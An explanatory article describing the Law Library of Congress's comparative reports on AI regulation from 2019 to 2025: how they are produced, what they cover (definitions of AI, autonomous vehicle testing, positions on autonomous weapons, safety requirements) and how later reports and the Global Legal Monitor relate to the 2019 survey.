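# The Law Library of Congress's comparative reports on the regulation of artificial intelligence

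## What are these reports, and how are they made?

The Law Library of Congress is part of the Library of Congress, the national library of the United States and an agency of its legislative branch. It holds nearly three million items and is the largest law library in the world. Its staff research US, foreign and international law for Congress, the courts, federal agencies and the public. One unit, the Global Legal Research Directorate, writes reports on how other countries' laws deal with a particular problem. Past subjects include gun control, refugees, organ donation and the public financing of elections.

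Between January 2019 and August 2025 the directorate produced four comparative reports on artificial intelligence (AI). Each covers several jurisdictions, meaning countries, territories, states or unions such as the European Union (EU) with their own body of law. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Selected Jurisdictions* (Gesley, Ahmad and colleagues, 2019) surveys AI law and policy around the world. *Safety and Security of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Gesley, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) came out in July 2023. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Around the World* (Cantekin, 2023), which came out a month later, lists laws and bills. *Use of Artificial Intelligence During Times of Conflict* (Gesley, Myers and colleagues, 2025) covers AI in war and related security matters.

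| Short name | Title | Date | Length | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2019 survey | *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Selected Jurisdictions* | January 2019 | about 130 pages | 62, including the EU |
| The 2023 safety report | *Safety and Security of Artificial Intelligence Systems* | July 2023 | 92 pages | 5, including the EU |
| The 2023 list | *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Around the World* | August 2023 | 24 pages | no fixed set: staff checked every jurisdiction they cover |
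| The 2025 conflict report | *Use of Artificial Intelligence During Times of Conflict* | August 2025 | 275 pages | 22, including the EU |

### The Law Library and the Congressional Research Service

The Library of Congress has another, better-known research body, the Congressional Research Service (CRS). Law librarians at the University of Wisconsin–Madison assumed in *Law Library of Congress Releases Collection of Research Reports Offering Comparative Analysis* (2022) that people who follow federal legislation would know CRS reports but might never have heard of the Law Library's.

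CRS writes policy analysis for Congress and also employs lawyers. In *Statement of Robert R. Newlen* (2026), the acting Librarian of Congress told a House subcommittee that CRS provides "trusted, nonpartisan analysis directly to Members and committees". Ravnitzky's *The Directorate of Legal Research at the Library of Congress*, an article from 2006 or later that uses the directorate's former name, calls CRS and the directorate sister organizations and notes that CRS has an American Law Division for studies of US law. The directorate specializes in foreign law, though the 2019 survey and the 2025 conflict report each have a US chapter.

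The Law Library and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) have both published on AI, and their reports show how their work differs. The CRS report *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also compares US and international approaches, but its summary begins with what Congress has and has not enacted and how the emphasis changed between the Biden and second Trump administrations. Its full title includes "Considerations for Congress". CRS analysts help legislators think about what they might do, while the Law Library's foreign law specialists, who are each responsible for the law of particular countries, report what those countries have done. The comparative summary of the Law Library's 2019 survey makes no recommendation to Congress.

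The Law Library's work is also more public-facing than that of CRS, though Congress is the first client of both. In the Library of Congress' *Fiscal 2027 Budget Justification* (2026), managers asked to move the Constitution Annotated, a reference work on how the courts have interpreted the US Constitution, from CRS to the Law Library, along with five staff posts. They argued that the Law Library's work has a public side, while CRS serves Congress.

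### From request to publication

A report normally starts with a question from someone in government. The Law Library of Congress' *Legal Reports* page lists the requesters as members of Congress, congressional staff and committees, the federal courts, executive agencies and "others". Some reports may have no single requester. The Law Library describes its collection as a response to "requests or recurring interest" from federal bodies. For fiscal 2026, its managers planned to identify topics themselves, deliver research to Congress and officials every month, and match at least ten products to the legislative agenda.

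The requesters of the AI reports are not on record. No requesting office appears on the cover of the 2019 survey or in the catalog entries for the 2023 list and the 2025 conflict report. Requesters were sometimes identified for older reports. For example, Ravnitzky's bibliography includes a May 2000 study of religious liberty whose catalog entry lists the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe as the requester.

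The directorate then divides the question by country. Its specialists know legal systems and work on any subject. Kelly Buchanan, then chief of one of the directorate's two divisions, explained in *Law Library Provides Global Legal Research* (Law Library of Congress, 2013) that a specialist might handle one country's taxes one day and another's family law the next. For the 2019 survey, 17 people divided up 62 jurisdictions and a chapter on international organizations. Astghik Grigoryan wrote ten of the country entries, including Belarus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Slovenia. Hanibal Goitom wrote all eight for sub-Saharan Africa. Ruth Levush, the Israel specialist, also wrote the entry on Jamaica.

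The entries vary a lot in depth. China's is about four pages long, while those on Sierra Leone, South Africa, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe all begin on the same page. Readers can't tell from length alone whether a country had little law on AI or the researcher had little source material.

One author then writes the comparative summary, which opens the report and compares the findings. Jenny Gesley did this for both the 2019 survey and the 2025 conflict report. Her 2019 summary has two pages of text and three maps, followed by well over a hundred pages of detail, so anyone who reads only the summary sees one specialist's selection from the work of 16 colleagues. For the 2023 list, researchers instead searched all the jurisdictions in their portfolios for laws and bills that specifically mention AI, and Cantekin is the list's only named author.

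The last step is publication. According to the Law Library of Congress' *The Most Viewed Legal Research Reports and Global Legal Monitor Articles*, a report goes online only if the office that requested it gives permission. The Law Library then posts it on its own website and on HeinOnline, a database of legal materials. The time between the date on a report and its announcement varies. Subscribers received the Law Library of Congress' *Safety and security of artificial intelligence systems* (2023) bulletin on July 31, 2023, in the same month printed on the report. The 2025 conflict report is dated August 2025, but the email announcing it, the Law Library of Congress' *Use of Artificial Intelligence During Times of Conflict* (2025), went out in December.

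The requester sets the question, so each report reflects what one client needed at the time. The 2025 conflict report, for example, covers cyber warfare, facial recognition, and AI-based procedures for a parliament that cannot meet as usual. The last topic looks very much like something a legislative office wanted to know about. The requester often chooses the countries too, so a country's absence from a report is not evidence that it lacks law on the subject. The 2019 summary gives no reason for its choice of "selected" jurisdictions.

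The public also sees only part of the output. Bulut (2025), in *A Holiday Greeting from the Law Librarian of Congress*, counted 1,053 in-depth research responses on foreign, comparative and international law in fiscal 2025, 313 of them for members of Congress. The online collection has just over 4,000 reports, although the Law Library has been writing them since the 1940s. By Ravnitzky's account, the directorate wrote 995 reports, studies and memoranda for congressional offices in fiscal 2004 alone, and four years at that rate would nearly equal the whole collection. The comparison is loose, because a response or memorandum can be much smaller than a published report, but it suggests that most of the work goes only to whoever requested it. The unpublished work may well include answers on AI.

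The public used to have far less access to these reports. Ravnitzky found that internal policy barred staff from distributing them to the public, that congressional guidelines discouraged wider circulation, and that the directorate had no complete list of its own publications. The Law Library has since opened much of its archive, and it still occasionally releases historical reports alongside new ones.

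### The specialists and their sources

Many of the specialists hold a law degree from their home country and a Master of Laws, a postgraduate degree, from the United States. In 2013 the specialists came from about 20 countries. Some had worked for legislatures, courts or agencies in places such as Eritrea, Israel, Mexico and New Zealand, and others had practiced or taught law in Argentina, China, Lebanon or Russia. Roll Call's *Law Library of Congress Experts Abound* (2009) profiled Gholam Vafai, a former justice of Iran's Supreme Court, and Issam Saliba, a native of Beirut who covered Iraq and had testified several times before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Some specialists stay for decades. In 1995 Levush wrote a legal analysis of moving the US embassy to Jerusalem, and she also wrote the Israel chapter of the 2025 conflict report.

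The Law Library offers research on more than 240 jurisdictions, many more than its permanent specialists can know at first hand. In January 2021 it listed 18 primary jurisdictions for these specialists, including Brazil, China, the EU, India and Russia, and explained that foreign-trained attorneys on special contract covered others. The contents list of the 2025 conflict report gives each author's job title. Foreign law consultants wrote the chapters on Iran and Ukraine, legal research fellows wrote those on Serbia and Turkey, and a legal research analyst wrote the one on Russia. Reference librarians wrote the chapters on international law and the United States. A consultant or fellow may know a country's law as well as any permanent specialist does, so the job titles don't rank the chapters by quality. But the list lets readers see who is responsible for each chapter, which many government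 publications do not.

The directorate's rule is to work from primary legal sources, meaning laws, regulations and official documents. The collection it draws on held material in nearly 140 languages in 2013. The reports cite their sources in footnotes. In the 2019 survey, a footnote to a web page gives the date the author last visited it and a second link to a copy saved at Perma, an archiving service. If a ministry later moves or deletes the page, readers can still see what the author saw. This is important because much of the evidence on AI regulation is in strategies and consultation papers on government websites.

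The rule could not always be followed on a subject as new as AI. In 2019 few countries had binding laws or regulations on it, so Gesley and her colleagues also used guidelines, ethics codes and government statements. Some footnotes cite secondary sources. The first footnote in the chapter on international organizations cites a page about the United Nations by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Readers can easily spot such cases in the footnotes, and those who need certainty on a point should check the sources cited there.

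### Disclaimers, updates and reuse

According to a notice on the cover of the 2019 survey, the report is for reference only, is not legal advice, and is not the official opinion of the US government. The *Legal Reports* page repeats most of these terms for the whole collection. A company that wants to know whether it may sell a product in Brazil, for example, needs a Brazilian lawyer who can look at the product. Similarly, the survey's separate chapter on Taiwan does not state a US position on Taiwan's status.

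The remaining term, which matters most for AI, is that the research is current only as of the date of writing, and the Law Library does not update a report unless it specifically notes that it has. Access dates in the 2019 survey's footnotes include December 10, 2018 and January 4, 2019, so its research ends at about then. The survey omits anything governments did afterwards, and its text on the website doesn't show whether the law has since changed.

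The Law Library covers later events in the Global Legal Monitor, which publishes short articles on new laws and legal developments around the world. The Monitor has been open to everyone online since May 2006. It replaced the World Law Bulletin, which the Law Library had produced since 1982 and which was mostly not available to the public. Staff published 506 articles in 2012 and 221 in 2025. Two of the ten most viewed articles from 2025 were about AI, one on a Brazilian bill to regulate its use and one on a French bill to require labels on AI-generated images on social networks. When the 2023 safety report came out, the Law Library of Congress' *New Law Library Report on Safety and Security of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023) directed readers to the Monitor for more on AI. The articles do not amend the reports, so anyone updating a chapter has to search the Monitor by country or topic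 and combine the changes. A country with no recent article may still have changed its law.

Anyone may copy and republish the reports without paying or asking. As works of the US government, they have no copyright protection in the United States under section 105 of the federal copyright statute. The Library offers them to users in other countries under CC0, a standard public-domain dedication. However, users may need the owner's permission for material that belongs to someone else, such as a photograph inside a report. The Library suggests the credit line "Law Library of Congress".

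## What did the 2019 survey cover and find?

In January 2019, Gesley and colleagues found many national AI strategies, expert committees and ethics papers, but governments were passing very little law on AI. The most advanced regulations they found covered only the testing of autonomous (self-driving) vehicles.

### Publication and scope

The Law Library put the survey online about six months after the January 2019 date on its cover. Price (2019), in *Reference*, noted on July 10, 2019 that the report had only recently appeared online, as a 138-page PDF and a web version. Slaw's *Law Library of Congress Report on Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gave the same account two days later. The Law Library of Congress' *New Report on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the official announcement, describes the survey as a snapshot of the law in January 2019 and gives no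 reason for the delay.

A ten-page chapter on international and regional bodies, by Tariq Ahmad and Jenny Gesley, follows the comparative summary. The remaining 117 pages contain 62 entries, one for the EU and 61 for countries and territories, in five regional groups.

| Region | Entries | Pages | Average pages per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Americas and the Caribbean | 5 | 15 | 3.0 |
| East and South Asia and the Pacific | 11 | 32 | 2.9 |
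| Europe and Central Asia | 30 | 56 | 1.9 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 8 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |

Almost half the entries are in the European and Central Asian group, which includes 22 of the 28 countries then in the EU, all but Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Greece, Romania and Slovakia. Brazil is the only South American country with an entry, although the survey also discusses a proposal on autonomous weapons that Chile helped write. The summary's statements about what "the majority of surveyed jurisdictions" think are therefore based on a sample that leans heavily toward Europe.

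### What counted as evidence

The specialists looked beyond binding law because, in Gesley's words, regulation was "still in its infancy". For example, Ahmad wrote that India had no laws or government guidelines regulating AI, but his entry of more than six pages covers a task force report, a discussion paper on a national strategy, four ministry committees, a defense task force, a draft data protection bill and police use of facial recognition.

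The survey also covers binding laws not written specifically for AI. The EU entry begins with the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018. Under it, people can have a human make or review a decision that an algorithm would otherwise make alone. The Brazil entry covers the country's data protection law of August 2018.

James Martin, who wrote the US entry, also used a stricter measure. In November 2018 he searched the text of bills in the 115th Congress for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and found it in 39 bills, four of which had become law. Anyone can repeat the search, but it misses bills on self-driving cars that don't use the phrase.

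The broad rule suited the time, since a legislator in 2019 would have wanted to know what other governments were planning. But it means that an entry in the survey is not evidence that a country regulated AI. Even the two-page summary mentions a Finnish political party's suggestion that Finland should eventually forbid non-autonomous cars. The footnote in the Finland entry cites a motion from the party's 2016 congress, not a law. The narrower rule that Cantekin followed for the 2023 list would have excluded the suggestion.

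### The definition of AI

Gesley took her definition of AI from the Oxford Dictionary, which describes it as the theory and building of computers that can do "tasks normally requiring human intelligence", such as speech recognition and translation. The definition is clear to a general reader and broad enough for 17 authors to cover facial recognition, driverless cars and court software.

It can't settle whether a particular product falls under a particular law. What "normally" requires human intelligence changes as machines improve, and the definition sets no threshold for how independently a system must work. Lawmakers need firmer boundaries, and Gesley and colleagues reported several quite different ones:

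- **South Korea:** a 2008 act defines an intelligent robot as a mechanical device that perceives its surroundings, discerns circumstances and moves voluntarily. Translation software fits the dictionary definition of AI but falls outside this one.
- **United States:** a 2018 defense act gives five alternative descriptions. They include systems that learn from data, systems that engineers designed to think or act like a human, and systems that act rationally to achieve goals. Congress also told the secretary of defense to produce a definition for the department within a year.
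- **EU:** in December 2018 an expert group proposed a definition based on goals. An AI system perceives its environment, interprets data, reasons about it and decides on the best action to reach a goal that people have set.
- **Singapore:** the Road Traffic Act defines an "autonomous system" by what the human does. The vehicle operates without a person's active physical control or monitoring.

The survey compares how governments responded to a loosely shared subject. Because the boundaries differ so much, readers can't use it to count how much AI law each country had.

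### National strategies and ethical frameworks

The summary's three maps cover national AI strategies, the testing of autonomous vehicles, and positions on lethal autonomous weapons systems (roughly, weapons that can choose and attack targets without a human decision). A world map works best when each country fits one category, and the entries show that assigning countries to categories took considerable judgment.

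Most of the surveyed jurisdictions viewed AI positively and hoped to lead the field. Many had written a national AI or digital strategy or were working on one. Gesley, citing a World Economic Forum article, named Canada as the first country to launch an AI strategy, in 2017. The Canadian government funded its strategy with CA$125 million in a budget dated March 22, 2017, and Japan's Strategic Council for AI Technology dated its own strategy nine days later. In 2016, a South Korean ministry had already published a master plan for an "intelligent information society". The plan called for large public investment in AI research and for legal and ethical reforms. Whether Canada came first therefore depends partly on what counts as an AI strategy.

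Not every strategy was a plan to regulate AI. Canada's was mainly about research and talent, with goals such as training more graduates and connecting research centers in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. China's July 2017 plan did include a timetable for law, calling for the first AI laws and ethical norms in some areas by 2020, an initial legal and ethical system by 2025, and improvements to that system by 2030.

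According to the summary, only the EU had published a specific ethical or legal framework for AI, and it was a draft. A group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission released the draft ethics guidelines on December 18, 2018, took comments for a month, and planned a final version for March 2019. A 2008 South Korean act had authorized the government to issue a charter on robot ethics, but ten years later the government had apparently not done so.

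Two entries sit awkwardly with the claim that the EU was alone:

- **Canada:** Ahmad reported that the Treasury Board had issued a Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect from November 26, 2018. Federal institutions had until April 2020 to comply. They were to complete an impact assessment before using software to recommend or decide, for example, whether to approve an application. However, the footnote links to a working copy marked "In Development".
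- **Mexico:** Gustavo Guerra reported that the government had published principles for its own use of AI in November 2018. They covered transparency, privacy, discrimination and people's ability to dispute a machine's decision. The administration left office on November 30, and Guerra could not find out whether its successor would keep them.

Both documents applied only to the government's own systems, which may be why Gesley didn't count them. The summary doesn't mention them.

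### Testing cars without a driver

Governments had far more binding law on autonomous vehicles, partly because of a change to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. The convention originally required every driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times. An amendment that took effect in March 2016 let member countries allow vehicles to take over driving tasks, provided the technology met UN vehicle regulations or the driver could override it or switch it off. The United States and China were not among the convention's 78 parties, and authorities in both countries wrote their own testing rules.

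Countries that regulated tests of self-driving cars on public roads generally required a human driver in the car who could take over. China's national rules of April 2018 required the test driver to stay in the driver's seat, monitor the vehicle and its surroundings, and be ready to take control at any time. Austria also required insurance, an accident data recorder that ran during every test drive, and a report of the results to the transport ministry.

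The summary then sets out the jurisdictions that differed from this pattern:

| Approach to driverless tests | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Legislation allowed experiments on public roads with no human driver in the car | Netherlands, Lithuania |
| No specific legislation, but officials could authorize driverless tests case by case | Spain, Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| The responsible authority had discretion to approve driverless tests | Singapore, Ontario (Canada) |
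| A regulation and a directive governed experiments, and a professional committee reviewed applications | Israel |
| The law did not specifically require a vehicle to have a driver | New Zealand |

These differences would have mattered to a company that wanted to run a test. In the Netherlands and Lithuania, legislators had already accepted the principle of testing without a driver. In Spain, Qatar or the United Arab Emirates, the company had no specific statute to rely on and depended on officials. Ontario required a driver in the seat unless the province approved a driverless test. Even then, someone on board or monitoring remotely had to be able to stop the car safely.

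New Zealand looks the most permissive, but only because its law had no explicit requirement. The transport ministry saw no obvious legal barrier to testing, though it warned that a crash could raise questions about who was at fault. According to the survey, the government had received no formal requests to test on public roads. The survey's source is a ministry web page last updated in October 2016, more than two years before the survey.

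The categories depend on whether a driver sits in the car, so they don't fit remote driving well. Estonia's main requirement was a driver either in the car or controlling it from elsewhere. A Japanese police circular of June 2017 allowed tests of remotely controlled systems with permission. The text of the summary mentions neither rule. It also leaves out the US states, although Nevada had passed the first American law on testing in 2011.

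The US entry describes a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an autonomous vehicle on test killed a pedestrian while a human operator was on board. Federal investigators found that the car's automatic braking was disabled and that the system had not warned the operator about the object ahead. Having a person in the car, as the usual rule requires, was not enough to prevent the crash. Arizona changed its testing order afterwards.

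### Positions on autonomous weapons

Countries had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or harm civilians indiscriminately. Most countries agreed that humans must keep meaningful control. The summary sorts their views on what to do next into four positions:

1. Adopt a new, legally binding treaty that bans the use of these weapons.
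2. Adopt a political declaration as a middle ground.
3. Oppose a treaty because basic principles are still ill-defined.
4. Take no action for now.

The text doesn't list which countries held each position, so readers have to use the map or the entries. Among the clearer cases, Pakistan wanted a binding ban, while Austria, Brazil and Chile jointly proposed negotiations on a binding instrument to keep weapons under human control. France and Germany proposed the political declaration.

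Other countries are harder to classify. The third and fourth positions both lead to no treaty and differ only in the reason. In 2018, US representatives argued that it was too early for a ban and that the existing laws of war were the right framework. These arguments could fit either position. France's president said he was "dead against" deploying such weapons, but his government opposed a new treaty. Belgium's parliament voted in July 2018 to prohibit the country's forces from using them, but Belgium opposed an international treaty.

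Laney Zhang's entry on China notes that on April 13, 2018, the country reportedly called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons. It also covers a position paper from two days earlier, in which China said that these weapons still had no clear, agreed definition and warned against prejudging the outcome in ways that might impede AI development. Together, the two show a more guarded position than the call for a ban alone.

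### What the summary leaves out

The summary lists surveillance as a topic but reports no findings about it. The China entry, however, has a full section on facial recognition. It describes a video surveillance system with 20 million cameras in 2017 and a police database intended to identify any of 1.3 billion citizens within three seconds.

The summary also omits a debate about liability. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for damage they cause. The Commission agreed to examine whether liability rules needed to change, but rejected a separate proposal for an EU robotics agency. Estonia was discussing a similar idea, giving algorithms a legal status like that of companies.

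### How deep the entries go and what they rest on

The entries differ in evidence as well as length. China's four pages have 29 footnotes. For the national plans and road-testing rules, Zhang cited the official Chinese texts, often citing specific articles, and linked to English translations of the plans. Jamaica's entry is about half a page, and its three footnotes all lead to the same newspaper article from June 2017. It ends by saying that the research located no specific regulations on AI applications, which is weaker than saying that none existed. The last five African entries share two pages at most. An entry's length does not show how heavily a country regulates AI, since India's entry is longer than China's.

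The sourcing is strongest where binding law existed. The sections on vehicle testing in Austria, China and Singapore cite specific provisions. Elsewhere, Gesley and colleagues often relied on news reports, law firm publications and consultants. For example, much of the section on Mexico's readiness for autonomous vehicles is quoted from an index by the accounting firm KPMG.

The chapter on international bodies needs particularly careful reading. Four of its first nine footnotes cite the same Future of Life Institute page, including the footnote for a long quotation about the UN telecommunications agency's AI summits. The section on weapons draws on Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Reaching Critical Will. Amnesty is the source for the figure of 26 countries that wanted a total ban, and Reaching Critical Will for the statement that momentum toward a treaty was growing. These groups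 followed the talks closely and may well have been right, but they were pressing for new international law. The chapter also cites the UN's own meeting records, which readers can use to check the groups' claims.

Readers can also find mistakes by checking the footnotes. According to the India entry, the transport minister said in July 2018 that he would not allow driverless cars because they would take people's jobs, but the newspaper article it cites is dated July 2017.

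## Did the later reports update the 2019 survey?

The Law Library of Congress never revised the 2019 survey, and none of its three later AI reports is a new edition. In July 2019 it told readers that updates would appear in the Global Legal Monitor, not in the survey itself. The later reports cover newer law in some of the same countries, but each deals with a different question. Most of the survey's 62 jurisdictions have no chapter in the later reports.

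Law Library staff have followed up reports on other subjects more directly. HeinOnline's May 2026 list of Law Library reports includes two with the same title on income tax in Puerto Rico, from 2004 and 2006, and a 2016 supplement to a study of animal trap laws. The Law Library described its April 2019 cryptocurrency report as containing updated information on tax and money-laundering law. None of the later AI reports has a title or description of this kind.

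### Safety and security in five jurisdictions

The 2023 safety report covers the legal requirements for safe and secure AI systems in Australia, Canada, the EU, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The announcement doesn't explain why these jurisdictions were chosen. The four countries are the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance, so one guess is that the requester wanted to know what close security partners were doing.

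Buchanan and Gesley wrote the report with Michael Chalupovitsch, Tariq Ahmad and Clare Feikert-Ahalt. It has 92 pages, or about 18 per jurisdiction, compared with fewer than two per jurisdiction in the 2019 survey.

The Law Library of Congress named four main topics in its announcement, and the chapters cover each where it applies. One is the definition of an AI system. For the 2019 survey, Gesley took a definition from a dictionary. By 2023 the legal definition had become a point of comparison, because it determines which products a law covers.

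Cybersecurity requirements are a much broader topic than the name suggests. In ordinary use, cybersecurity means protecting computers and data from attack. The announcement's list includes:

- managing the risks that a system creates
- governing the data that goes into it
- keeping records
- giving users information about it
- human oversight
- an appropriate level of robustness, which roughly means that the system keeps working properly when conditions change or something goes wrong
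- conformity assessment, a check that a product meets the legal requirements

Several of these phrases are also titles of articles setting requirements for "high-risk" systems in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act. Much of the framework for this part of the comparison therefore seems to come from the EU's bill. That is sensible, since the EU had the most detailed proposal, but a country that handled the same risks through product safety or consumer law could look less active than it was.

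General privacy law often governs the narrower topic of personal data security, whether or not the law mentions AI. The remaining topic is AI security policy across the supply chain. One company may train a model, another may build it into a product, and a hospital or bank may use it. A weakness that enters at one stage can cause harm at a later one, so a government has to decide what it expects of each organization. "Policy" can include government guidance as well as law.

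In July 2023 none of the five jurisdictions had enacted a general AI law. The EU intended to adopt its AI Act by the end of the year, and the Canadian government had introduced an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022. Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had not advanced any similar legislation. Some of the five had general laws with specific provisions on AI, and all five applied general legislation to it. Much of the report therefore describes either older laws applied to AI or bills that could still change.

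For Canada, the safety report partly updates the 2019 survey. Ahmad's 2019 entry covered a research strategy and a directive on the federal government's own use of automated decisions. By 2023 the government had a bill before Parliament. Together, the two reports show Canada moving from rules for its own departments toward a general statute. But the safety report doesn't cover the 2019 survey's other main subjects, the testing of autonomous vehicles and positions on autonomous weapons.

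### A list of laws and bills

The 2023 list covers many more countries, with far less detail on each. Cantekin divided it into a comparative summary, a table of jurisdictions and a table of international organizations. The Law Library announced it on September 5, 2023, and the legal research blog beSpacific reproduced its introduction the same day (*Daily Archives*, 2023).

According to the introduction, the list's entries for countries, their states or provinces, and the EU must be adopted or formally proposed legislation that refers specifically to AI or to systems that use AI. Each must have legal effect, or be a proposal for something that would, so the researchers left out guidance and policy documents that don't. Cantekin writes in *Introducing the Law Library’s New Multi-jurisdiction Report on Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the list covers both primary legislation (acts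 of a legislature) and secondary legislation (regulations that ministries and agencies make under those acts). The entries give citations and, where available, links to the texts.

The 2019 survey had a much looser rule for what to include, which also allowed guidelines, ethics codes and government statements. The table shows how both rules apply to the same kinds of document.

| Document | Example | 2019 survey | 2023 list |
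|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy | Canada's 2017 AI strategy | Included | Excluded |
| Ethics code | Mexico's 2018 principles for government use of AI | Included | Excluded |
| Bill that mentions AI | A bill in the US Congress containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" | Included | Included |
| General privacy law that never mentions AI | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation | Included | Excluded |
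| Nonbinding document on AI from an international organization | A set of recommendations to member countries | Included | Included |

The General Data Protection Regulation is a borderline case. It doesn't contain the phrase "artificial intelligence", but it does regulate decisions that software makes without a person, so a researcher could argue that it refers to systems that use AI. Canada's 2018 directive on automated decisions is also borderline. Federal institutions had to comply with it, but it was an administrative instrument and not an act of Parliament, so researchers could disagree about whether it had the kind of legal effect the rule requires.

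The requirement of legal effect doesn't apply to international organizations, so the list can include a nonbinding declaration from an international body while leaving out an almost identical one from a national government. This makes sense, because such bodies seldom make binding law and a strict rule would leave their table nearly empty. But the two tables have different criteria, so adding them together would be misleading.

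The list also includes bills that may never pass, so a country could appear because one legislator introduced a proposal that never reached a vote. Readers have to check whether the text behind each entry was adopted or only proposed.

#### Why the country counts don't show a trend

Comparing the 62 jurisdictions of 2019 with the number on the 2023 list would be a misleading way to judge whether AI regulation spread or shrank, because the number also depends on each report's scope. For example, the Law Library covered 130 countries in a June 2018 report on cryptocurrency regulation but only 46 jurisdictions in another report ten months later. The later report focused on laws that protect financial markets and investors, and it left out countries with no policies or pending laws on that narrower question.

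For AI, the differences in method both lower and raise the count. The narrower rule for 2023 excludes a country that has only a strategy or an ethics code, even if nothing there has changed since 2019. The wider search adds countries that the 2019 survey did not cover, including any that already had a relevant law in 2018. The figure of 62 is not a count of countries with AI law. The 2023 total would also depend on whether one counts a state or province separately from its country.

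Readers can still compare one country at a time by taking only the laws and bills that mention AI from its 2019 entry and setting them beside its entry on the 2023 list. For the United States, they can start with James Martin's 2018 search for bills.

Cantekin reported that some jurisdictions had adopted general frameworks, either by setting basic rules and ethical principles for AI or by creating bodies to oversee it. Others had passed laws on particular uses, such as employment decisions by private companies, self-driving vehicles and the monitoring of illegal online content. In some places, public bodies that used AI to make decisions had to meet transparency and bias requirements.

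This looks like real growth since 2019, when the only specific framework in Gesley's summary was an EU draft. The looser 2019 rule would have included any general AI law in the countries examined, so the change in rules can't explain why such laws appear only in 2023. But some of them may come from countries outside the 2019 sample.

The two 2023 reports came out within about five weeks of each other and could appear to conflict. According to the safety report, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had no specific AI legislation like the EU's proposal. Any of them could still qualify for the list with a single provision on AI in a general law. People who cite the list as a count of countries that regulate AI confuse having an AI law with having a law that mentions AI.

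### AI during times of conflict

The title of the Law Library of Congress's 2025 conflict report names 21 jurisdictions, but the email announcing it gives the number as 22. The correct number is 22, because the contents list includes a chapter on Serbia, by Milica Skaro Raicevic, that the title omits. Louis Myers's chapter on international law doesn't count toward the 22.

Twenty-one people wrote the report's 24 parts. Each jurisdiction has about 11 pages on average, more than in the 2019 survey but fewer than in the 2023 safety report. The Law Library of Congress email lists five topics for the national chapters:

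1. whether the jurisdiction has enacted or proposed specific legislation on AI
2. rules on AI in cyber warfare and cybersecurity
3. use of the internet and social media during conflicts, including terrorist attacks
4. enhanced facial recognition of people during conflicts
5. special AI-based procedures for a legislature that can't meet as usual

Only some of these topics concern armed forces. Police may use facial recognition during an emergency, and rules on social media affect civilians and private companies. Together, the topics suggest a client interested in how a whole government would function during a war or major attack.

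Autonomous weapons do not appear in any of the five topics, although one of the three maps in the 2019 survey was about them. Myers's chapter is the most likely place to find newer treaty discussions. But a reader who wants to know how Pakistan's or Austria's position, for example, has changed since 2019 won't find a national chapter on either country.

The email gives no findings, unlike the Law Library's announcements of the two 2023 reports, so readers have to go to the chapters. These are useful even to someone with no interest in war because, under the first topic, each should show whether the jurisdiction had enacted or proposed AI legislation by about August 2025, two years after the 2023 list.

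Four jurisdictions from the 2023 safety report have chapters in the 2025 conflict report: Australia, Canada, the EU and the United Kingdom. Buchanan, Ahmad, Gesley and Feikert-Ahalt wrote these chapters, and all four had worked on the safety report. Ahmad had also written Canada's entry in 2019, so a reader who follows Canada through the three reports benefits from one specialist's knowledge of the subject over more than six years, although the questions changed each time.

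At least 40 of the 62 jurisdictions in the 2019 survey have no newer chapter. The 2023 safety report and the 2025 conflict report together have chapters on 23 jurisdictions, and one of these, Colombia, had no entry in 2019. Germany, Singapore, South Korea, Spain and the Netherlands are among those without one. For every jurisdiction without a newer chapter, the 2023 list is the only later report in the series that could contain anything new, and it gives only citations and brief descriptions. New Zealand has a newer chapter, but it dates from July 2023.

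### What the Global Legal Monitor adds

Articles in the Global Legal Monitor usually cover one event in one country, as some titles from the Law Library of Congress list for 2025 show:

- "Brazil: Senate Advances Discussions on Bill to Regulate AI Use" adds a development that the 2019 survey couldn't have covered. The Brazil entry in 2019 had dealt with a general data protection law.
- "France: Bill Introduced to Require Labeling of AI-Generated Images on Social Networks" concerns a particular use of AI. It covers the introduction of a bill, so a reader needs a later source to learn whether the bill passed.
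- "Mexico: New Transparency and Data Protection Laws Enacted" doesn't mention AI in its title. Someone updating the 2019 entry on Mexico would still want to read it, because that entry covered privacy and transparency in the government's use of AI. A search for "artificial intelligence" in article titles would miss it.

The Monitor can also cover countries that the reports leave out. None of the AI reports has a chapter on Chile, but in 2025 the Monitor reported that Chile's framework law on cybersecurity had entered into force.

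The articles work well as alerts, but there are too few of them to keep 62 entries current. In 2025 the Monitor published, across all subjects, less than one article per jurisdiction the Law Library covers. Large countries and prominent bills are likely to get more attention than a minor regulation in a small country. The Monitor therefore reports new developments in AI regulation, as the Law Library told readers it would, but it doesn't systematically update the 2019 survey's entries.

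### Reports in 2026

The Law Library was still publishing comparative reports in 2026, and a fifth on AI may follow or may already be out. HeinOnline's May 2026 list includes new reports by Buchanan on the legal framework for civic space in Australia and by Gesley on the protection of livestock during transport in 13 jurisdictions. Both specialists worked on the AI reports, but their jobs require them to cover unrelated subjects too.

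HeinOnline arranges the list alphabetically by title, so the four AI reports, which begin with "Regulation", "Safety" or "Use", are not together. A new report's title could begin with any word. It helps to search the whole list for "artificial intelligence" and then check related subjects. For example, the Law Library's September 2019 report on government responses to disinformation covers social media in 16 jurisdictions. It overlaps with one topic in the 2025 conflict report, but its title doesn't mention AI.

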